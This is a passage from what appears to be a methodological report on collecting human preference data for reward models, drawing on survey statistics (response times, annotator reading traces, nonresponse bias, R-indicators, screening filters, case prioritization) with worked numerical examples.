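| Difference in value (r) | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
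| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Between r = 2 and r = 4, people's choices hardly change, but their decision time roughly halves. Telling the two cases apart from choices alone would therefore take a great many comparisons.

Sawarni and colleagues use this relationship to train reward models. When a = 1, the strength of a preference equals the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the average decision time. Estimating the time and plugging it into this formula works badly, because any error in the estimated time carries over into the estimated preference. They therefore designed a training objective in which small errors in the estimated time largely cancel out. For linear rewards, they proved that the usual method's error grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences, while their method's error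 grows only polynomially. Their method also did better in experiments with artificial data and with a dataset of about 500,000 generated images.

Sawarni and colleagues simulated the choices and response times in those experiments from the drift-diffusion model, so their results show how much recording response times would help if people behaved as the model assumes. A recorded response time also includes the time a person needs to take in the options. That time may be nearly constant for pairs of images, but for text it varies with length and difficulty, and reading two long responses may take far longer than choosing between them.

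People seem to behave roughly this way in simple tasks. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, reanalyzed a 2017 experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of that difference (0.0001 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss). The response time carried 0.035 bits, which is much more but still very little for any one decision. The same difference in closeness also had six times as much influence on some participants' choices as on others'.

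The bars had a correct answer that anyone could see, but comparisons of AI responses often don't. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those where an important difference is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Both can split choices evenly, and a standard reward model will treat both as indifference. Xing suggests that response times could help separate them. This may work when annotators suspect a problem and search for it. But an annotator who never notices the error may answer quickly and confidently, and the short response time would then suggest a clear preference when the annotator had missed the error.

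*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tests recorded times on text, a harder setting. Its method makes weaker assumptions than the drift-diffusion model. It uses only the order of times within groups of similar cases, so it never compares a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data.

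They then applied it to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI responses, grouping the comparisons by annotator and length of text. The reward model that used response times predicted 72.4% of held-out preferences correctly. A version that ranked the comparisons at random got 72.2%, so the times added practically nothing. One likely reason is that MultiPref's timer kept running while annotators rated the strength of their preferences and justified them. A developer could avoid this by separately logging when the annotator makes the first choice.

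Agreement between annotators indicated the strength of a preference much better. Four people had judged each pair in MultiPref, and using their level of agreement in training raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over standard training. It also matched the standard method's score with about 30% fewer pairs, but this did not reduce the labor by 30%, because each pair needed four judgments. Asking annotators directly whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

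Using response times to infer the strength of a preference is well supported in theory and for brief visual tasks, but unproven for the long texts that make up most preference data. Response times should therefore not be expected to replace a second annotator.

### How annotators read two responses

More detailed records can show how people spent their time. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The 300 participants came from Prolific and judged ten pairs each. They moved the mouse over blurred text to reveal a little at a time, which recorded what they read, in what order and for how long.

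In 54% of cases, participants went back to a section after leaving it. They returned to the response they eventually chose 38% of the time, to the rejected response 25% of the time and to the prompt 26% of the time. Among those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the response they chose, perhaps to confirm a decision they had mostly made. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing likewise found that people tended to choose the bar they had looked at for longer. In both cases, looking may have influenced the choice or followed from it.

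Participants often stopped reading before the end of a response, so the words they skipped clustered there. They skipped more words in rejected responses than in chosen ones. Stopping early is sensible when a response is plainly bad from its first line. But if a response begins well and ends with dangerous advice, the participant's preference may not reflect the ending, and a reward model trained on such preferences is unlikely to learn to penalize it.

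Re-reading was more common among participants who agreed with each other, while switching between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. Participants who disagreed also read about 7% more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. This fits the idea that close decisions take longer, but the difference is too small for a developer to infer much from it about any single comparison.

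Skimming had no clear relationship with agreement. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality, which is true, but two people who both miss the same final paragraph can still agree. De Langis and colleagues also suggest flagging annotators who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure, although they found that re-reading accompanies agreement. For now, such records are more useful for improving the task than for judging individuals. If most people skip the endings, the developer could shorten the responses or ask a question about the last paragraph.

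### Slowing down people who rush

Staff can also use paradata to intervene while someone is working. When a web survey respondent answers faster than anyone could read the question, the software can display a message asking the person to take more time. Conrad, Tourangeau, Couper and Zhang tested such messages in six experiments (*Reducing Speeding in Web Surveys by Providing Immediate Feedback*, 2017). People who received the messages rushed less on later questions than a control group, and dropout did not noticeably increase.

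There is less evidence that answers improved. The messages raised accuracy on simple arithmetic questions for one subgroup, and in one experiment they reduced straightlining, which is giving the same answer to every question in a list. A person can respond to a warning by waiting longer without reading more carefully.

A preference task needs a time threshold that depends on the length of the text. The items in de Langis and colleagues' study averaged 356 words including the prompt, so anyone who chose within ten seconds could not have read most of them, but ten seconds is enough to read two one-line replies. A platform that tracks reading could show annotators a more specific message, for instance that they have not yet opened the end of the second response.

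Such messages are part of the protocol, so a developer that introduces them partway through should first give them to only a random half of annotators. If annotators start reading to the end because of the messages, their preferences about long responses may change.

### Experts, AI agents and consent

A fast answer may come from an expert. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of Python functions can spot a bug in seconds, while a careful person reading in a second language may need several minutes. Setting the same minimum time for everyone would remove some of the best annotators, and rewarding slowness would be no better. It is safer to compare each person's speed with their own usual pace on texts of similar length, and to look for other signs of carelessness, such as always choosing the response on the left.

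Some accounts may be run by AI agents, which can operate a web browser and have begun to appear in online panels. Checks designed to catch careless people offer little protection, because an agent can process every word, answer consistently and wait a plausible time before it clicks. A real person may also paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice. In either case, the developer records a model's preferences as if they belonged to the target population. A developer that keeps only its most thorough and consistent annotators might favor agents over people. Paradata alone can't solve this, so the developer also needs to control recruitment, for example by verifying identities or inviting people through a channel that is hard to join many times.

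Closer monitoring would also make consent more pressing. De Langis and colleagues obtained consent before recording anyone and removed identifying information before the analysis. They warn that mouse movements, like other behavioral data, could identify people. The NSFG's staff, by contrast, noted toys and locked gates at homes whose residents had not yet agreed to anything. These outward observations are fairly mild, but a continuous record of how someone reads is more intrusive, and an annotator who depends on the income may not feel free to refuse it.

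A developer should therefore tell annotators what it records, why, how long it will keep the data and whether the records can affect their pay. Where possible, people should be able to decline detailed tracking and still do the work. Those who decline may differ from those who accept, so the developer should compare the two groups' choices before generalizing from the tracked group to everyone. Tracking can also slow people down. Some participants in de Langis and colleagues' pilot complained of this, and the researchers recommend adjusting pay to compensate.

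## Measuring who is missing from each round

Paradata mostly describe people who have joined a round. A developer also needs to know who is missing and how much their absence changes the result. Survey statisticians have a short formula for the error this causes, and the R-indicator in the plan above is a way to monitor part of it.

### How absence biases a result

Suppose that person i in the target population takes part in a round with probability ρᵢ, that person's response propensity. Let yᵢ be 1 if the person prefers the blunter of two responses and 0 otherwise. On average, the round will have Σρᵢ annotators, and Σρᵢyᵢ of them will choose the blunter response. Their share is therefore approximately Σρᵢyᵢ / Σρᵢ, which equals the mean of ρy divided by the mean of ρ. Subtracting the true share, ȳ, gives the bias:

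bias = (mean of ρy − ρ̄ȳ) / ρ̄ = cov(ρ, y) / ρ̄

Here cov(ρ, y) is the covariance of propensity and answer. It is positive if the people most likely to take part tend to prefer the blunter response. If the covariance is zero, there is no bias even when few people take part. Otherwise, the same covariance causes a larger bias when average participation, ρ̄, is lower.

Eckman and colleagues expect the covariance to differ from zero in many annotation tasks, because the same traits can affect both whether people do the work and how they judge. A keen cyclist who resents cars in bike lanes may be more willing to label photographs of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation in them. Eckman and colleagues cite studies in which age and education affected whether annotators saw Wikipedia comments as attacks, and in which conservative annotators flagged anti-Black language less often.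 Many projects don't record annotators' traits, so they can't detect such effects.

An invented population of three groups shows how the bias can change between rounds:

| Group | Share of population | Prefer the blunter response | Take part in round 1 | Take part in round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 70% | 40% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
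| Everyone | 100% | 56% | 33% | 32% |

In round 1, 59.7% of annotators choose the blunter response, which is 3.7 points too high. In round 2, 62.8% do, which is 6.8 points too high. The result rose by 3.1 points even though nobody changed their mind and overall participation hardly fell.

All of this movement is drift, because the population stayed at 56%. It would not trigger the plan's 5-point alarm. The plan's rule on group shortfalls would trigger sooner, because group C supplies only 12% of annotators in round 1 instead of the 20% it should.

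### The R-indicator

Staff can't calculate the covariance during a round, because they don't have the absent people's answers. They can, however, estimate how unevenly people take part. For this purpose, Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, proposed the R-indicator:

R = 1 − 2S

S is the standard deviation of the propensities. It can't exceed 0.5, so R lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when everyone is equally likely to take part. In round 1, the three groups' propensities differ from the average of 33% by 7, 3 and 13 points, so

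S = √(0.5 × 0.07² + 0.3 × 0.03² + 0.2 × 0.13²) = 0.078

and R is about 0.84. In round 2, S is 0.14 and R falls to 0.72. With real data, staff don't know the propensities and have to estimate them from traits recorded for everyone they invited, usually with a regression model similar to the NSFG's.

R also gives an upper limit on the bias. The covariance of two quantities can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.5, so the bias can't exceed 0.5 × S / ρ̄, or (1 − R) / (4ρ̄). This limit is 11.8 points in round 1 and 21.9 points in round 2. The actual biases are much smaller because the correlation between propensity and preference is only about 0.31. That correlation is nearly the same in both rounds, so the bias grew almost entirely because participation became more uneven.

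R can be misleading when few people take part. Suppose that participation in round 2 were a tenth as high in every group, at 4.5%, 2.5% and 1%. The mix of annotators would be the same, and so would the error, but R would look nearly perfect:

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2 with a tenth of the participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall participation | 33% | 32% | 3.2% |
| Choose the blunter response | 59.7% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
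| Bias | 3.7 points | 6.8 points | 6.8 points |
| R | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| S / ρ̄ | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Worst-case bias | 11.8 points | 21.9 points | 21.9 points |

Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem point out that response propensities have less room to vary when participation is low. A developer whose invitations mostly go unanswered should therefore monitor the coefficient of variation, S / ρ̄, instead of R alone. *Optimizing quality of response through adaptive survey designs* (Schouten, Calinescu and Luiten, 2011) includes it among its quality measures as "maximal bias".

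Small rounds can also look more representative than they are. If staff keep only the traits that have a statistically significant effect on participation, then with ten people they will probably find none, give everybody the same estimated propensity and report an R of 1. To compare rounds, they should use the same list of traits each time and publish the list with each result. They also need a margin of error for R. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem estimated theirs by recalculating R on 200 random resamples of the data.

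### How well response rates predict bias

The overall response rate is simpler to calculate than R, but a rising rate can hide a worsening sample. In a Dutch survey of living conditions in 1998, interviewers spent a second month pursuing people who had not yet responded. Government registers held the true figures for the whole sample, so Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem could check the effect:

| | After one month | After two months | Whole sample |
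| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response rate | 47.2% | 59.7% | – |
| Receive a social allowance | 10.5% | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| Have a parent born abroad | 12.9% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

Both estimates moved slightly further from the truth. R, calculated from region, age and ethnic background, also fell with each additional contact attempt, so in this case it correctly indicated that the estimates were getting worse.

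A manager who tries to maximize the response rate may deliberately leave out a group. Schouten, Calinescu and Luiten invented a survey in which people over 35 were more likely to answer a web questionnaire. With a budget of €5,000, the plan that produced the highest response rate invited nobody aged 35 or under, and R was 0.44. With €40,200, enough to follow up the web questionnaire with personal visits in both age groups, R reached 0.98. An annotation vendor paid per comparison has a similar incentive to recruit whoever is easiest to find.

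Response rates still contain some information about bias. In *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, Brick and Tourangeau (2017) reanalyzed 959 bias estimates from 59 studies. They dropped four problematic estimates and expressed each remaining bias as a percentage of the full-sample figure, ignoring its direction. For example, an estimate of 44% would be off by 10% if the full-sample figure were 40%. Tourangeau gives these details in *Science and survey management*.

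Across the 955 estimates, the correlation between response rate and bias was −0.19. Surveys with higher response rates had somewhat smaller biases, but response rate accounted for less than 4% of the variation in bias. The correlation was stronger for each study's average bias, though how much stronger depended on how the studies were weighted. When studies with more estimates counted for more, it was −0.40 for all estimates and −0.55 for proportions alone. When every study counted equally, it was −0.26 and −0.32.

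Differences between studies accounted for 21% to 40% of the variation in bias, and the rest was among estimates from the same study. This fits the formula, because every question in a survey shares the same average participation and spread of propensities, but the correlation between propensity and answer differs by question. For preference data, higher participation may therefore reduce the average error across a round, as Brick and Tourangeau argue, but be a poor guide to the error on a particular topic, such as medical advice. The evidence is also only correlational, so surveys with high response rates may have been better run in other ways.

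### Limits of the R-indicator

Beaumont, Bocci and Haziza (2014), in *An Adaptive Data Collection Procedure for Call Prioritization*, object more fundamentally to judging a sample by its balance. Managers can balance a sample only on recorded traits, and analysts can later use weights based on the same traits to correct the imbalance. They conclude that managers should instead try to make the weighted estimates more precise.

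To test their approach, they simulated a telephone survey with three groups of people, a fixed budget and a limit of 25 calls per person. They compared four policies:

- Equal effort for everyone
- Fewer calls to groups close to their target response rate
- More calls to groups with low propensities, to even out response
- More calls to groups with high propensities, to maximize response

All four policies gave unbiased estimates when the propensity to respond was the same for everyone, or for everyone within a group, but biased estimates when it was strongly correlated with the answer (0.67). Neither R nor the response rate was a good indicator of the bias. When propensities were known, reducing calls to groups near their targets gave the smallest overall error, and maximizing response gave the largest.

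A correlation of 0.67 is a severe test, since it is more than double the correlation in the three-group example. But the simulation does show the main weakness of R, which is that it doesn't reflect differences between people within the groups that staff have measured. If outspoken members of group A are more likely to join than reserved ones, and also prefer blunter responses, R will be the same as if both were equally likely to join.

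Researchers can rarely check for such hidden bias, because they need answers from people who did not respond. *A Validation of R-Indicators as a Measure of the Risk of Bias* (Roberts, Vandenplas and Herzing, 2020) uses such answers from the Swiss part of the European Social Survey. In 2010, the survey interviewed 1,506 of the 2,850 people in its Swiss sample, and a short follow-up questionnaire then obtained answers from 583 of those who had not taken part. R was 0.79, based mostly on register data such as age, nationality, marital status and region.

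Respondents and nonrespondents differed by more than chance would explain on nine of 17 questions. For seven of the nine, the answers were correlated with the estimated propensities, so the register data gave some indication of the difference, but they gave none for the other two. Respondents were more likely than people in the follow-up to have complete trust in the justice system (54% compared with 47%) and to meet people socially often (52% compared with 43%).

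Weighting by the same register data did not narrow either gap. The gap in trust grew from 7 to 9 points, and the gap in socializing stayed at about 9. Satisfaction with democracy still showed a 12-point gap, although it was correlated with the propensities. These results are a serious concern for preference data, because trust in institutions could plausibly affect how much caution or deference to experts people want from an AI model, and age and nationality may not reveal that trust.

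The largest gap between respondents and nonrespondents on any question was about 15 points, within the worst-case limit of 35 points implied by the data. However, a limit that wide is not reassuring. The follow-up also reached fewer than half of the nonrespondents, and those who refused twice may differ even more.

R is still worth calculating. Roberts and colleagues describe a study of 14 datasets in which better-balanced samples generally had less bias on other questions, even after weighting. They also describe simulations in which R could be high whether a sample had no bias or was biased by something unmeasured. A fall in R is therefore a good reason to investigate a round, but a high R is weak evidence that the round is unbiased.

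### Group rates and outside benchmarks

When R falls, staff need to know which group caused the drop. Response rates for each group show this and are easy to explain to a vendor. But they make a tiny group look as important as a large one, and examining one trait at a time can hide a shortage of, say, older women in rural areas.

Partial R-indicators account for group size by dividing the variation in propensities among traits or groups. In round 2 of the example, group C accounts for 49% of the variance, A for 43% and B for 8%. Group C contributes the most, despite being only a fifth of the population, because its participation is so far below average. Group A contributes a large share because its participation is above average, which a list of groups with low response rates would not show.

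A developer should also ask annotators a few questions whose answers are already known for the target population. These usually cover age, education and region, and an official survey can supply the figures for a national population. The Swiss results suggest adding a few questions about attitudes, such as trust in institutions, if a good survey has asked them in the same words. If 54% of adults trust the courts and 70% of annotators do, the developer has found a difference that demographic questions might have missed.

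Benchmarks only help if annotators answer truthfully. Eckman and colleagues note that some crowdworkers give false demographic details to protect their privacy. Promising workers that these answers won't affect their access to work, and keeping that promise, may reduce the problem. Annotators who match the population on every benchmark may still have different preferences about AI responses, which the reference sample checks more directly.

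Schouten, Calinescu and Luiten distinguish measures based only on background traits and paradata from those that also use survey answers. For a measure of the second kind, staff can estimate the covariance between response propensity and preference among the people who responded. This ties the measure to the topic of the survey, but it assumes that the same relationship holds among those who are missing. The result can also differ from question to question, so a developer should choose a few important topics in advance.

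### Pools with no list of invitations

A developer can't calculate response rates or the R-indicator without the vendor's invitation records. *Indicators for Representative Response Based on Population Totals* (Shlomo, Skinner and colleagues, 2009) develops versions of the R-indicator that use population totals.

Totals are also enough to calculate the coefficient of variation. Divide each group's share of annotators by its share of the target population. In round 2 of the example, this gives:

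| Group | Share of annotators | Share of population | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70.3% | 50% | 1.41 |
| B | 23.4% | 30% | 0.78 |
| C | 6.3% | 20% | 0.31 |

Each ratio equals the group's propensity divided by the average propensity. The standard deviation of the ratios, weighted by each group's share of the population, is 0.44. This is the same coefficient of variation as before, and half of it gives the same worst-case bias of 21.9 points. The developer can calculate all of this without knowing how many people the vendor invited.

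The ratios combine every reason for absence. Members of group C may not have heard of the work, may live in a country the vendor doesn't serve, may find the pay too low or may fail the entry test. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it is still useful to have the vendor's invitation records to help tell the causes apart.

The bias formula can also allow for prolific annotators. The developer replaces ρ with m, the number of comparisons that a person is expected to supply:

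bias = cov(m, y) / m̄

Suppose participation is the same as in round 1, but members of group A do 100 comparisons each and everyone else does 50. The blunter response's share of choices rises from 59.7% to 63.6%, and the bias doubles to 7.6 points. R stays at 0.84 because the same people took part. A developer should therefore compare each group's share of both the annotators and the comparisons with its share of the population.

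When a few people supply most of the data, it matters which individuals are missing, as well as which groups. In Anthropic's early project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied 80% of the data, or roughly 4% each on average. Replacing one who chose the blunter response 90% of the time with someone who chose it 40% of the time would lower the overall rate by 2 percentage points. If both belonged to the same group, no measure of group balance would change.

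### Screening as a form of exclusion

Developers also affect who is missing when they reject applicants. Eckman and colleagues say that language annotation projects commonly admit only workers who pass a quiz or do well on test items. In the bias formula, failing the screening counts the same as never applying. A person's propensity is the chance of hearing about the work, multiplied by the chances of applying, passing the screening and staying.

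Screening is most dangerous when it depends on the preference the developer wants to measure. OpenAI took this risk when it selected InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers. Suppose that everyone in the three-group population applies, that the researchers like blunt responses, and that 80% of applicants who share this taste pass, compared with 60% of the others. The accepted annotators then choose the blunter response 62.9% of the time, compared with 56% for all applicants.

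That bias is as large as the one in round 2, but R is 0.94 because the three groups have similar pass rates of 74%, 70% and 66%. Weighting the groups back to their correct shares would reduce the result only to 62.3%, because the screening has also changed which people represent each group, and demographic balancing can't correct for that.

Researchers have good reasons to screen annotators. Someone who can't follow the instructions, or can't read the language well, may choose a response they would reject if they understood it. Agreement with researchers is a reasonable test when an item has a right answer, such as whether a summary contains an invented fact. It is a poor test when the question is whether a joke is too crude, because someone who disagrees may simply have a different opinion.

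Ghafouri and colleagues reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts in PluriHarms by removing inconsistent annotators, even though this filter looks more neutral because it does not require anyone to agree with the researchers. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65, so the filter mostly removes people with more permissive views.

Demographic checks would probably not have revealed this. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from age, sex, education, income, politics and several psychological traits, but found no strong relationship. A developer could apply the filter, see the same demographic mix as before and wrongly conclude that nothing important had changed.

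Their measure of inconsistency is questionable. They sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. By this measure, someone who rates every prompt about self-harm as very dangerous looks more consistent than someone who carefully separates requests for help from requests for methods. Some of the permissive annotators may therefore have seemed inconsistent because they made finer distinctions, which would be a poor reason to exclude them.

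The size of the effect is also uncertain. In simulations with panels of five annotators, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 18.6%. Some changes in either direction are expected with such small panels, so the link between consistency and severity is better established than the exact number of reversals.

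Still, their argument for filtering deserves weight. If a person gives the same greeting three very different scores, we can learn little about that person's values from those scores, and counting them equally with considered judgments doesn't make the data more democratic. Inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so ordinary quality control may not be enough. When the ratings concern safety, a developer may also consider mistaken leniency worse than mistaken caution. But Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting by their measures improves a reward model.

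A fairer filter would use enough repeated items, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per person. Suppose an ordinary annotator repeats a choice 68% of the time, as in the small retest described earlier. If the filter excluded anyone who matched fewer than half of their earlier choices, this person would have a 19% chance of being excluded through bad luck with five repeated items, but only about a 3% chance with 20.

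The developer can measure any filter's effect by paying a random sample of the people it rejects to judge the anchor items, much as the Swiss researchers questioned nonrespondents. If the rejected people choose at random, their results on most items should be close to 50%. If they consistently prefer one kind of response, the filter is removing a view they hold. The developer can then limit the filter to the items on which their answers are noise, or keep their answers and report the result with and without them.

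## Directing effort at under-represented groups

In survey research, case prioritization means giving some members of the sample more effort than others. When a round is short of one group, staff can spend the remaining recruitment budget on the people most likely to join, which buys more comparisons per dollar, or on those least likely to join, which makes participation more even.

### Easy recruits or hard ones

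Tourangeau explains in *Science and survey management* that the bias formula gives some support both to pursuing people who are easy to recruit and to pursuing those who are hard to recruit. Easy recruits raise average participation, the formula's denominator, while hard recruits usually reduce the numerator, the covariance between people's propensity to participate and their answers. But easy recruits can also increase that covariance, because they tend to resemble the people who have already joined. In *Optimizing Call Attempts Using Response Propensity and Marginal Yield Analysis*, Sobrino and Boudiaf (2026) sorted the sample of a Canadian social survey into five groups by predicted response. The group most likely to respond was made up of affluent, small households, and the least likely of precarious households with few digital means of contact. A manager who pursued only the most likely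 group would get a large sample of affluent people.

Take round 2 of the three-group example, where 56% of the population prefers the blunter response. Suppose the population is 10,000 people, and a recruit from group C costs four times as much as one from group A. The same money then buys 1,000 more annotators from A or 250 more from C:

| Extra recruitment | Annotators | Choose the blunter response | Bias | R |
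| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,200 | 62.8% | 6.8 points | 0.72 |
| 1,000 from group A | 4,200 | 64.5% | 8.5 points | 0.53 |
| 250 from group C | 3,450 | 60.4% | 4.4 points | 0.79 |
| 1,000 spread so that participation rises 10 points in every group | 4,200 | 61.2% | 5.2 points | 0.72 |

Raising participation by the same amount in every group leaves the covariance unchanged, so the bias falls because average participation is higher. A clearer invitation might have this effect, which is the best case for maximizing response. Concentrating the effort on group A recruits just as many annotators but gives a worse result than doing nothing.

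Recruiting people who are easy to reach is still the better choice when the groups hardly differ in their preferences, or when the round is small. With 100 annotators, chance can move a result by about 10 percentage points, so adding people from any group may help. With 3,200, chance accounts for less than 2 points, and the bias from under-representing some groups matters more.

Tourangeau also describes a compromise, which ranks people by their chance of responding, multiplied by their weight and the value of their answers, and divided by the cost of getting those answers. Other things being equal, this favors people who are more likely to respond. If costs and weights are equal, the answers of someone in group C with a 10% chance of joining have to be valued 4.5 times as highly as those of someone in group A with a 45% chance for the two to rank equally. The ranking therefore depends heavily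 on how staff set the values.

### What happened when surveys tried it

Most of the surveys that tested case prioritization tried to even out participation across groups. In 16 experiments, the NSFG asked interviewers to prioritize a random subset of certain households. These households received significantly more calls in seven experiments and had significantly higher response in two. If priority had no effect, about one of 16 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The results are therefore good evidence that interviewers sometimes complied, but only weak evidence that the extra calls raised response.

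*Use of Paradata in a Responsive Design Framework*, the researchers' own account, is more favorable. It covers three kinds of intervention in the 2006–2010 survey and concludes that they changed what interviewers did, improved efficiency, and made response rates more even across subgroups. In a later NSFG experiment, simply flagging the priority cases raised response and reduced the calls needed per interview, especially compared with having interviewers and supervisors plan an approach to each case.

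Paying interviewers more for hard cases did not work in a trial reported by Peytchev, Riley and colleagues (2010) in *Reduction of Nonresponse Bias in Surveys through Case Prioritization*. They used earlier data from a panel of American homeowners and renters to predict who was unlikely to respond, then randomly assigned those people to a control group or a priority group. Interviewers earned a bonus of $10 for each completed interview in the control group and $20 in the priority group, except for a period in the middle when the bonuses were $0 and $10. The response rate was 90.8% in the priority group and 89.8% in the control group, a difference well within chance. Interviewers made about five contact attempts per person in both groups.

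Estimated propensities nevertheless varied less with the larger bonus, with their standard deviation falling from 0.070 to 0.054 and R rising from 0.86 to 0.89. Yet the estimated bias was larger for eight of the 12 survey questions, because propensities had become more strongly correlated with the answers. Peytchev and colleagues think the drop in variation was spurious. Since the bonus changed neither effort nor response, this is more convincing than the interpretation, sometimes given by reviewers, that prioritization backfired. An effect would also have been hard to find in this trial, because everyone in it had taken part before and interviewers could visit priority and control households on the same trip. The trial does show that R can rise by chance without the estimates improving.

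Statistics Canada tested a mixture of the two strategies on two telephone surveys. The first trial, described in Laflamme and Karaganis (2010), *Implementation of Responsive Design (RD) for CATI Surveys at Statistics Canada*, ran for eight weeks in 2009, with about 10,000 cases in each of two arms. Under the new design, staff first prioritized the cases most likely to respond, and later the regions and other groups that were lagging. The response rate was 74.0% under this design and 74.1% in the control group. In the second trial, a survey of labor and income in early 2010, the rates were 72.8% and 73.0%. The new design may have saved interviewer hours, but Tourangeau finds no clear effect on representativeness. Laflamme and Karaganis say that representativeness improved in 2009, but they give no figure for the control group. The agency was satisfied enough to continue. *Statistics Canada's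 experiences in using Paradata to manage Responsive Collection Design* (Laflamme, 2018) reports that it was running up to five such surveys at once by the fall of 2015.

The clearest success came from the Netherlands, where Luiten and Schouten changed the whole approach to each household instead of asking interviewers to try harder. The usual consumer confidence survey was by telephone only. In the experiment, the households least likely to cooperate received a paper questionnaire, the most likely received a web invitation, and those in between could choose. Telephone interviewers then followed up. They called the hardest households to reach on every shift, and the best interviewers handled the people most likely to refuse. *Science and survey management* gives the resulting rates:

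| Group of households | Usual survey | Tailored survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest to contact: share contacted | 84.2% | 87.1% |
| Easiest to contact: share contacted | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| Least likely to cooperate: share cooperating | 62.7% | 65.1% |
| Most likely to cooperate: share cooperating | 79.2% | 74.7% |

R rose significantly, from 0.77 to 0.85. The overall response rate rose from 62.8% to 63.8%, which was not significant, and costs were 2.6% higher. Much of the extra evenness in cooperation came from a 4.5-point drop in the rate among willing people, while the rate among the least willing rose by 2.4 points. Tourangeau, Brick and colleagues (2015) later remarked in *Adaptive and Responsive Designs* that survey researchers understand how to lower response propensities better than how to raise them.

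The experiment can't show which change mattered most. Paper questionnaires helped partly because they reached households whose telephone numbers no longer worked, and the tailored survey also had two extra weeks. Assigning the best interviewers to the hardest cases did less than expected. Many people in the least cooperative group were ill, away or unable to speak Dutch well enough. Among those who could take part, cooperation in the usual survey was similar in all four groups, between 76% and 83%. A translated questionnaire would probably have done more than a persuasive interviewer to help people with language problems take part.

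Tourangeau concludes that responsive and adaptive designs have made respondents somewhat more representative, with little effect on response rates or costs. This seems fair, though the average combines trials in which interviewers barely changed their behavior with a few in which they approached people very differently. Simulations with Swedish data suggest that even modest gains are worth having. Weighting removed some of the bias, but less bias remained afterwards when the respondents already resembled the full sample. Beaumont and colleagues are therefore only partly right that analysts can correct the imbalance after data collection.

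### Newer evidence from statistical agencies

The US Census Bureau has used case prioritization for years on the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which follows about 53,000 households. At the start of collection, it tells interviewers to give priority to about a fifth of their cases. *Combatting Attrition Bias using Case Prioritization* (Tolliver, Fields and colleagues) describes an early experiment that reduced the bias from people dropping out, at least before weighting.

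*Case Prioritization in the SIPP* reviews the results from 2017 to 2021. On average, R was 2.1% higher among new households and 5.8% higher among returning ones than expected without prioritization. Interviewers again complied poorly, attempting fewer than half of the high-priority cases within a week, although the instructions called for at least one attempt. The gains were consistent but may not be statistically significant. From 2019 there was no control group, so the paper estimates the effect by matching priority cases to similar ordinary ones. Those years also included a government shutdown and a pandemic.

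Peytchev, Pratt and Duprey (2022), in *Responsive and adaptive survey design*, got a stronger result by choosing cases differently. Ordinary response models identify the people least likely to take part, whether or not their answers would be unusual. They instead left out strong predictors of nonresponse that were unrelated to the survey's questions, and used traits that were related to them. The intervention reduced nonresponse bias by more than a quarter, or almost one percentage point, while more effort under the usual protocol did not reduce it. They had unusually good benchmarks, including an extensive follow-up of nonrespondents, but they simulated who would have responded without the intervention, so the comparison is less secure than a randomized one.

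The Census Bureau planned a similar change of target for the 2019 National Survey of College Graduates. NCSES's *2019 NSCG Adaptive Survey Design Experiment Goals, Interventions, Monitoring Metrics* describes an experiment with 8,000 new and 10,000 returning sample members, plus control groups. Staff would choose cases by how much each was expected to reduce the error in key estimates, and would use R instead if the predictions were poor. They could add effort or withhold it, for example by pausing telephone calls or not sending a paper questionnaire.

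Recent work has focused more on saving money. In 2025, researchers presented simulated results for a design for the Census Bureau's American Community Survey that identifies households interviewers can stop visiting. Sobrino and Boudiaf of Statistics Canada write that the agency can control its budget partly by giving priority to high-probability cases, although they add that under-represented groups may warrant more attempts. They also cite Coffey and Elliott (2023) as showing that data-driven interventions could cut costs by about 10%. Saving money is a sensible aim for an agency with a shrinking budget, but this work hasn't strengthened the evidence on representativeness since 2021.

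### Remedies for an annotator pool

Capping each person's work is the easiest remedy, because it lowers participation where it is too high. In the earlier example, where members of group A did 100 comparisons each and everyone else did 50, a cap of 50 would cut the bias from 7.6 points to 3.7. But the developer would also lose some of its most practiced annotators, who would lose income. The developer should announce the cap at the start and watch for people who open second accounts to get around it.

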